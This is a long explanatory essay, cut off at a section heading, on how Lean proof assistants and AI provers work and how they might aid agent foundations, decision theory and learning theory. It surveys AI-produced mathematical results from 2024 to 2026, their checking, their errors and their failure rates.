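# AI provers and proof assistants in agent foundations and learning theory

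## Proof assistants, AI provers and the theory they might help

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every step of the proofs. The main examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Work on Coq began in 1984, and in 2005 mathematicians used it to check the proof that four colours are enough for any map. Most mathematicians nevertheless stayed away from proof assistants. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, explained in Asterisk in 2025 that this was because writing a proof for a machine takes much longer than writing it on paper.

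With language models, AI provers, meaning any AI systems that produce proofs, can now do much of the slow writing. Since 2024, these systems have gone from competition problems to open research problems. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, are theorists who try to define precisely what an agent is, how it should make decisions and what a learner can guarantee, and then prove results about these questions. An AI prover could help them a great deal if finding and checking proofs is the slow part of their work, but it will help much less if the slow part is working out what to prove.

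### A five-line theorem

Here is a small theorem in Lean, adapted from Lean's *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the language's tutorial:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_is_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n to be even if there is some k with n = 2 × k. The second line states that m + n is even, given a proof hm that m is even and a proof hn that n is even. The last three lines are the proof. It unpacks hm into a number j and the fact hj that m = 2 × j, and does the same for hn, with k and hk. It then gives j + k as the number required by the definition, so it remains to show that m + n = 2 × (j + k). The command `rw` (short for "rewrite") replaces m and n with 2 × j and 2 × k, and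 multiplies out the bracket using `Nat.mul_add`, a fact from Lean's library. Both sides are now 2 × j + 2 × k, which completes the proof.

Commands like `rw` are called tactics. Nobody has to trust them, because a tactic only builds a piece of a proof, and the finished proof goes to Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks every step. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, says that a kernel has to work out the type of an expression, reduce expressions to simpler ones, decide when two expressions are equal by definition, and check the specifications of new inductive types. According to the guide, writing a kernel takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of a determined amateur. Much of the appeal is that only this small program has to be correct, even when a proof runs to a million lines and comes from a source that nobody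 trusts.

The kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what its author meant. If a typo changes the 2 in the definition of `IsEven` to a 3, `IsEven` picks out the multiples of three. The number 2 doesn't appear in the proof, so the proof still goes through, and Lean accepts `sum_is_even` as a theorem, though it is now a theorem about multiples of three. Lean's reference manual explicitly separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means.

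A file can also pass without containing a full proof in two ways. One is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts any theorem with `sorry` after the `:=`, though it gives a warning. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), an introduction for programmers, uses it to "prove" that 2 = 3. People use the placeholder legitimately to lay out a long argument as a chain of lemmas and fill them in later. The project to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean worked this way. In July 2025 its main file contained what looked like a proof, but it relied on lemmas that still ended in `sorry`. A development is sorry-free when no `sorry` remains.

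The other way is an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms (among them the axiom of choice), but users can add more. With 2 = 3 as an extra axiom, Overreacted gets Lean to accept 2 + 2 = 6 without an error. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, recommends caution but also describes a legitimate use, which is exploring the consequences of an idea before investing the time to build a model of it. That would suit a speculative field well. But Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, and anything can be proved from inconsistent ones. The command `#print axioms` makes the assumptions easy to find by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A leftover `sorry` appears in the same list.

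The proof above cites one library fact, and a research-level proof may cite hundreds. Most of these facts come from mathlib, the main community library of mathematics written in Lean 4. It has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website. The 2026 lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* give about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, which is undated and presumably older, lists 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors. If a proof needs something mathlib lacks, users have to build it first.

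### Two kinds of AI prover

Some AI provers take a problem described in English and return an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The problem can involve any concept the user can explain, even one that isn't in a proof assistant's library. But language models write wrong proofs as fluently as right ones, so a person has to check that each step follows, that the cited theorems exist and apply, that no case is missing, and that the argument proves what the user asked.

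Other AI provers write Lean. They submit a proof, read the error messages, and try again until the kernel accepts it. An early example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to Asterisk, DeepMind had too little Lean text to train on, so it used a language model to translate mathematics from prose into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. During training, one part of the system set gradually harder problems and another tried to solve them, and only proofs that Lean accepted counted. Some of the translations stated different theorems from the originals. This did little harm to training, since the proofs of those theorems were still correct. But a researcher who wanted the original theorem would not have a proof of it, and Lean would not report an error.

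General-purpose chat models can also supply Lean proofs. Lean's *2 + 2 = 4*, a starter problem on a public leaderboard, gives a statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. In the spring of 2026, users filled in the proof with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, and with Aristotle, a specialised prover from the company Harmonic. The problem is too easy to measure ability, but it illustrates the usual arrangement, in which one party writes the theorem and an untrusted agent supplies the proof. Rute (2025) described this arrangement when proposing a checking tool on the Lean community's chat. The tool in AXLE's *verify proof* works the same way. It takes the statement first, then checks the candidate proof against it, and reports invalid Lean separately from valid Lean that fails to prove the statement.

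When an AI prover writes its proof in Lean, a person no longer has to follow the argument. They still have to read the statement and every definition it uses, look at the list of axioms, and make sure that the code has not tampered with the checking. This last step is warranted because Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. Formal checking saves an enormous amount of work when a one-line statement has a hundred-page proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, but it may save almost none when a two-page proof rests on ten new definitions. Much of alignment theory looks more like the second case.

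### The three fields

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and trust, with the aim of helping AI alignment. A typical problem involves an AI system that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and that could build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve building the successor, the system must be able to infer "this action is safe" from "the successor has proved this action safe". That amounts to trusting its own proof system, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out the straightforward way of doing so. Researchers call this the tiling problem. A May 2025 post by James Payor, listed in GreaterWrong's *Agent Foundations* index, works through a small result on it. The title of a 2023 talk by John Wentworth, listed in the same index, summarizes the case for the whole field: "AI Would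 Be A Lot Less Alarming If We Understood Agents".

Decision theory studies what an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Its best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take a closed box, or the closed box together with an open one that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is therefore worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and taking both yields a thousand dollars more whatever the chance that the million is there.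 The problem is mostly a thought experiment for people, but it is closer to a practical matter for AI systems, because anyone with a copy of a system can run the copy to predict what the original will do.

Learning theory studies what a learner can infer from data, and how fast. A typical task is to prove a regret bound. If a learner takes action $a_t$ in round $t$ and suffers the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

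$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a),$$

that is, how much worse it did than the best single action in hindsight. A regret bound is an upper limit on this quantity (more generally, on the gap to the best strategy in some comparison class). If the bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The research agenda AISI's *Learning Theory*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains the interest for alignment. Training data fix a model's behaviour only on the inputs that they contain, and infinitely many functions fit the same data while differing everywhere else. A model can therefore do well in training and act unsafely afterwards, and theory might predict when. The agenda is also frank about a limit of regret bounds: they are guarantees on average, and a single error could still occur, which is little comfort where a single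 error does the damage.

### Formalising and mechanising

Mathematicians who use Lean usually use "formalisation" to mean writing a known proof in the proof assistant. In alignment theory, the word covers two separate jobs. To formalise is to replace an informal idea with a precise mathematical definition or statement, which can be done on paper. To mechanise is to write definitions and proofs in a proof assistant so that a computer checks them. For example, evenness was formalised in antiquity, and the five lines above mechanise it.

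AISI asks how rapidly models forget safety constraints during continued training, and whether that rate has an upper bound. Before a prover can work on this, someone must define safety constraints, forgetting, and the rate to be bounded. Newcomb's problem, by contrast, has too many formal versions. Lean could confirm in seconds that each theory recommends what its supporters claim, but this would not settle which theory is right. For agents, the GreaterWrong index lists "Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem" (Alex Altair, 2024), "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science" (Altair, 2025), and "We are confused about agency" (Cole Wyeth, February 2026). Titles are thin evidence, but these fit a field where definitions are often still missing. Learning theory is better off because everyone agrees on the definition of regret.

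AI provers mainly speed up mechanising proofs. They may also help somewhat with turning informal ideas into definitions, since a proof assistant rejects a definition that contains an undefined term, and a language model can draft several candidate definitions in minutes and test them on simple cases. Choosing among the candidates requires a judgement about what the idea was supposed to capture.

### The order of work

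A project that uses these tools has roughly six steps, and people still do more of them than those excited about AI mathematics might expect.

1. Choose a question. People do this. Asterisk in 2025 described the ability to come up with theorems worth proving as something like "taste", and as a goal that AI for mathematics had yet to reach.
2. Check what the libraries contain. People and AI systems share this work. Searching is easy to delegate, but if a basic concept is missing, somebody has to decide whether building it is worth the trouble.
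3. Write the statement. An AI system can draft it. A person has to read the draft, along with every definition underneath it, and confirm that it says what they meant.
4. Obtain a proof. This is the step that AI provers have taken over furthest. People step in when the prover gets stuck, often by splitting the theorem into lemmas.
5. Check the proof. For Lean the kernel does nearly all of it, and a person looks over the axioms and confirms that the theorem is still the one they asked for. For prose, a person reads the whole argument.
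6. Judge what the theorem means. People do this as well. A theorem about the tiling problem may concern idealised reasoners with unlimited time to search for proofs, and somebody has to argue that it tells us anything about a neural network that has neither the time nor the proofs.

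## What AI systems have proved in mathematics since 2024

AlphaProof earned its silver-medal score in 2024 on school problems that were very hard, but the people who set them knew the answers, and DeepMind had people translate them into Lean by hand before the system began. Several models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who had dismissed such models as too error-prone then began to try them on research. By September 2026, OpenAI said it had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

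These results are a poor guide to whether an AI system could solve a researcher's own open question. They depend heavily on who chose the problems and how much people helped, and the announcements rarely mention failed attempts.

### Early attempts on research problems

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches more for mathematical objects than for proofs. A language model writes Python programs that construct objects such as arrangements of points, and the system repeatedly modifies the programs that do best. In 2025 Terence Tao of UCLA and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, working with two DeepMind mathematicians, tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months, while the team, who were outsiders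 to many of the fields, spent a day or two on each.

The Erdős problems became the usual testing ground for provers. Paul Erdős left hundreds of short questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). OpenAI's researchers withdrew the claim, but the search was still useful because papers on the same problem often use different terms for it. A similar search is probably a good first step for anyone with an open question. New solutions to Erdős problems followed in early 2026.

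The organisers of First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, gave entrants one week to prove ten lemmas from the organisers' own research. The organisers had proved the lemmas but not published the proofs, so a literature search would not be enough and the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the organisers solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

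OpenAI ran a model that was still in training on all ten problems. After hearing from experts, OpenAI judged that five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought the model's proof of the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. The proofs were in ordinary prose, so a proof assistant's kernel could not check them. The phrase "limited human supervision" may understate how much people did during the week. They suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand steps after experts had commented, passed drafts between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

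Across all entrants, with varying amounts of human help, models solved more than half of the ten problems. Scientific American quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models and would have been very surprised by ten. Kevin Barreto, who follows these systems closely, thought the models had struggled. For a theorist, the withdrawn proof may matter more than the score. OpenAI employs strong mathematicians and had every reason to check carefully, but it still misjudged a proof for a question that already had an unpublished answer.

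### Prominent open problems

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. Let $u(n)$ be the largest number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among $n$ points in the plane. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about $2n$ pairs, since each point has four neighbours and each pair has two ends. A finer grid does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so if we shrink the grid until the distance $\sqrt{65}$ becomes 1, each point away from the edge has 16 partners, and the total rises to about $8n$. Erdős pushed the idea as far as

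$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

For infinitely many values of $n$, the model found arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works. This exponent is small (for a million points, $n^{0.014}$ is about 1.2), but it stays fixed as $n$ grows, so the conjecture is false. The grid construction works because sums of two squares correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. The model replaced these with larger number systems that have richer symmetries, and used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well,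 but nobody had expected them to apply to distances in the plane.

OpenAI's general-purpose model solved this problem while staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. They had not singled this one out. Outside mathematicians checked the written proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In that paper, Bloom asked whether the proof had taught anybody something about discrete geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes".

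Over the summer, the company published OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It chose problems on which nobody had improved the main result for at least ten years. The list is remarkably broad:

- upper bounds on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions;
- upper bounds on the size of error-correcting codes;
- a non-sofic group, meaning one that finite permutations cannot approximate;
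- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns operator algebras;
- lower bounds on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent of a matrix;
- a theorem on playing many copies of a two-player quantum game at once;
- a proof that even approximate answers to the closest vector problem, a lattice question related to cryptography, are hard to compute;
- the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point;
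- a lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers;
- results on two conjectures about graphs that avoid a given pattern.

The arguments came from an internal version of the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the results but does not claim human authorship of the arguments, because it thinks that would misrepresent how they were produced. It put the cost of the tokens at roughly 2,000 dollars. The wording suggests a total for all ten problems, but Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, read it as the cost of each. Either way, the total is far less than a mathematician's annual salary. Willison also noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without getting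 a result.

The Navier–Stokes problem took far more money and guidance. The equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize problems in 2000. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

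On 1 September 2026, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents and also set some easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier problems, a similar question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this result to build on, and used another OpenAI system to pass the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalising it in Lean.

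Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents could build on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who work in Madrid and had developed a way to produce a singularity by combining infinitely many smooth layers of flow. Their method needed an outside force on the fluid, and the combined force was rough. The remaining problem was to make that force smooth, as the prize problem requires.

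Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' models to work on closely related problems, and they announced their results twelve hours before OpenAI did. In a statement, Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen it, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

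### What the checking has turned up

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians generally believed that the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Gómez-Serrano thought that the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

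A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the manuscript and the Lean code line by line in several places and showed that they do not match. One lemma in the manuscript bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function by the first $m+4$ derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs $m+5$, which makes it weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Another bound has an extra quantity in its Lean version, and the proof again uses a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen conclude that the Lean code supports the final theorem but gives no assurance about the 166-page manuscript, though they do not say the manuscript is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does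 not add up*. The mismatch matters a great deal to somebody who wants to reuse a lemma from the middle of the paper, but hardly at all to somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

The next release was too large for anyone to check this way. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from the same internal model. The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and of a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

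The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke the argument in one and affected the two related ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI has also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is not the error rate, since reading all 722 carefully takes far longer than a few weeks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

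Readers disagreed about the writing too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the texts he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers had.

People outside OpenAI also cannot tell who came up with the questions. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. Several mathematicians doubted that anybody at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and suspected that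 the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer when a journalist asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model has started to choose some of the questions as well as prove the results, at least in fields where the literature is full of half-stated questions.

At the end of October OpenAI claimed three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hundreds of papers rely on this assumption about how slow certain computations must be. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, the complexity theorists who are to lead the checking include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego.

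Another of the three concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part, and a committee of five physicists approved the proof on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did so by checking that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages of prose, which OpenAI had not released. The committee therefore relied on Lean's kernel to check the proof itself.

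Later in November Alpöge announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and published the proof in Lean. Some members of the Lean community were already fully confident in the proof while others were still assessing it, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting.

### How often attempts fail

In April 2026 Tao described the record so far as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The failure rate can be roughly measured for the Erdős problems, where a database of AI attempts shows a success rate of 1 to 2 percent.

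Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has turned 68 open Erdős problems into a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. On a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Counting all attempts, the number solved rises to five, at a cost of over 220,000 dollars, or more than 44,000 dollars per solution. The 2,000 dollars that OpenAI quoted for its "Ten advances" covers only the successful searches, so the two figures are compatible. Compute is cheap for a problem the model can solve, but you usually don't know beforehand which problems those are.

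OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems for its October release and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. This is only a rough guess, because a group may answer several problems, the company may have held back solutions it found dull, and some of the proofs may be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which its model failed, which would be more informative than any overall rate.

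That model is not available to the public. For researchers who use released models, Epoch's figures are probably the better guide. Judging by them, a particular open question, chosen because somebody cares about the answer, will most likely stay open after a serious attempt. Someone who has forty questions and would be glad of an answer to any of them has better odds. The odds should also be better for a lemma that nobody has tried hard to prove than for a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, since models solved over half of the First Proof lemmas, which were closer to the first kind.

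All these rates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's First Proof model solved two of the problems when first tried, and at least three more over the following days as its training continued.

### What the solved problems have in common

Nearly all of the solved problems have short, precise statements. The unit-distance conjecture can be stated in one line. The Navier–Stokes problem takes longer to state, but the Clay Institute had published an official text, so OpenAI could give versions A to D to its agents unchanged, without anyone having to decide what counts as a singularity.

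They also belong to fields with an extensive literature. The unit-distance proof combined existing number theory with an old geometric construction. The Navier–Stokes proof followed work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the Yang–Mills proof built on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official Yang–Mills problem, believes that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the half of the problem about massless particles, and guesses that a proof of it is "pretty far off". His comparison is useful because the two halves share a subject and an official statement, and differ mainly in how much earlier work there is to build on.

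Success was also easy to recognise. AlphaEvolve receives a numerical score for each object it constructs. A proof of a conjecture or of its negation settles the question, and both sides of the argument have agreed to that standard in advance.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this pattern. First, the companies chose most of the targets, and a company that wants to show off a model will choose problems whose solution everybody can recognise. Vague problems are missing from the list of successes partly because nobody chose them. Second, the 63 problems that remain unsolved in Epoch's set are as short and precise as the five that were solved, and many of them also have a long literature. A precise statement therefore lets a prover start work but is only weak evidence that it will succeed.

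One case fits the pattern less well. Five mathematicians, including Jordan Ellenberg and Geordie Williamson, wanted to know how large a certain measure of complexity can get for pairs of permutations, which are ways of shuffling a deck of cards. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines to search for large values. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrinks to about five lines when the number of cards is a power of 2. The group studied those lines and discovered that the permutations form high-dimensional cubes. Williamson said that this structure had been in front of them for 50 years. Nobody had asked about it before the search, and it took people who knew the field to recognize it.

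### What has changed for mathematicians

Tao says AI has sped up the secondary tasks in his work more than the core of it. In 2025 he singled out searching the literature, and by April 2026 he had added searching long lists of problems for easy ones, which he called tedious and thankless. Williamson can now do in 20 minutes an experiment that would have taken him two weeks, though most such experiments still fail. Gómez-Serrano estimates that he spends two-thirds of his working time with AI.

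Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich uses AI models mainly as conversation partners. He says that nearly all their output is a bit wrong, and that the people who benefit can tolerate this and pick out the good ideas. Ernest Ryu worked in much the same way when he used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question in optimisation. He checked each attempt himself and fed the correct parts back.

Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues came closer to having a model help with the central idea. They were studying ways to place a sphere inside certain geometric spaces, and first asked a system built on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case. The proof was correct and easy to follow, and it revealed a structure they had not noticed. They used this to sketch a much more general argument, and had the model fill in the details. Vakil considers the first proof the real contribution. He also asked who should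 get credit for the idea, but did not have an answer. Theorists with an unfinished definition might work the same way, since a clean proof of a simple case can show which assumptions the result needs.

In his essay on First Proof, "Mathematics in the Library of Babel", Litt judged it very likely that the technology "is bigger than the computer". By August, at a meeting of mathematicians at OpenAI's offices, he also worried that high-quality mathematical research might end and human expertise in the subject might disappear, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between the AI companies and mathematicians.

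Tao made his remarks before the autumn, and since then AI seems to have given some help with the core. Marcus du Sautoy of Oxford says that AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. In October, Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his research and made it simpler. He was glad to have the problem solved, but the proof gave no intelligible reason why the result holds, and weeks later he knew of nobody who understood it.

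## AI-assisted results in learning theory, statistics and optimisation

Researchers in learning theory, statistics and optimisation prove regret bounds, study when algorithms converge, and look for guarantees that hold for any data. This mathematics is closer to formal alignment theory than discrete geometry or fluid dynamics is. Many of these researchers also publish statements on how they used AI, which show fairly well what the model did and what people did.

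### Nesterov's accelerated gradient method

Ernest Ryu's 42-year-old question is about minimising a convex function $f$, one whose graph is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step downhill,

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{1}{L}\nabla f(x_k),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the slope can change. The gap between $f(x_k)$ and the minimum shrinks like $1/k$, and the points $x_k$ settle on a single minimiser. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov added momentum to the steps, and the gap then shrinks like $1/k^2$. But nobody knew whether the points still settle. On a flat bottom, $f(x_k)$ could approach the minimum while the points drifted back and forth for ever.

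Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, proved that the points do settle. They began with a continuous-time version, in which a point $X(t)$ moves according to

$$\ddot X + \frac{3}{t}\dot X + \nabla f(X) = 0.$$

Other researchers had proved convergence with any number above 3 in place of the 3, but their estimates break down at 3 itself. For each minimiser $z$ there is an energy

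$$\mathcal{E}_z(t) = t^2\,(f(X) - \min f) + \tfrac12 \lVert t\dot X + 2(X - z)\rVert^2,$$

which never increases and so tends to a limit. Now suppose that $X$ keeps returning close to two minimisers, $a$ and $b$. If we subtract $\mathcal{E}_b$ from $\mathcal{E}_a$, the terms with $f$ cancel, and what remains is

$$t\,h'(t) + 2h(t) = H(t), \qquad h = \lVert X-a\rVert^2 - \lVert X-b\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the difference of the energies. Since $H$ has a limit, $h$ must have one too. But $h$ is close to $-\lVert a-b\rVert^2$ whenever $X$ is near $a$, and close to $+\lVert a-b\rVert^2$ whenever $X$ is near $b$. Both can hold only if $a = b$.

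The argument is simple in hindsight, but Ryu and several others had missed the subtraction in earlier attempts. With GPT-5 Pro he needed around twelve hours over three days and nearly a dozen approaches, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025). About 80% of the model's arguments were wrong. Ryu filtered these out, picked the ideas worth developing and decided when to drop an approach. He found that the model checked its work better in a new chat. Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with producing the final argument, while OpenAI describes a flawed suggestion that Ryu recognised as useful and developed himself.

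After Ryu announced the result, GPT-5 Pro produced a complete proof from a single prompt, on the third try. The prompt suggested looking at pairs of possible limit points, which Jang and Ryu consider a mild hint. However, GPT-5 and later models fail when asked directly about Nesterov's original method, which moves in steps, but succeed when given the continuous-time proof to adapt. Much of the credit therefore goes to the human decision to study the simpler, continuous-time version first.

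An early version of the paper also claimed partial results when the 3 is replaced by values from 1 up to 3. Jang and Ryu later found an error that invalidated the whole argument for these results. They had checked this part less carefully because it was a side result and looked like a plausible extension of the main proof.

### Whether more data always helps

COLT, the main conference on learning theory, published an open problem in 2019 on whether learners always improve, on average, with more data. Viering and Loog asked the question again in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) for maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable.

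Even the simplest case was open. Draw $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance $v$. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is $\hat v_n = \frac1n\sum z_i^2$, and its expected error is

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{N}(0,v)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,\hat v_n))\big],$$

the average extra loss from predicting new data with the fitted distribution instead of the true one. Is $\mathcal{E}_{n+1}$ always smaller than $\mathcal{E}_n$?

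Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, showed that it is, as soon as $n$ is above 2 and the error is finite. Their formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \tfrac12\big(\psi(t) - \log t\big) + \frac{1}{2(t-1)}, \qquad t = n/2,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The error is about 0.82 for three data points, 0.36 for four and 0.23 for five. To show that it always falls, use the bound $\psi'(t) < 1/t + 1/t^2$. The slope of the formula is then less than

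$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{t^2} - \frac{1}{(t-1)^2}\right),$$

which is negative.

People did much less here than in Ryu's case. Sellke and Yin gave the one-dimensional problem to an unreleased version of GPT-5.2 Pro, and it returned a correct proof for normal distributions in any number of dimensions. The public version extended the result when they asked short follow-up questions, such as whether anything similar held for other distributions. It also solved the original problem on its first attempt without seeing the earlier proof. Sellke and Yin checked the proofs, edited the text and wrote the introduction. They found one mathematical mistake, a reversed inequality that did not affect later steps. The proof is short, so the problem may have stayed open for six years partly because few people had tried it.

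### A counterexample in statistics

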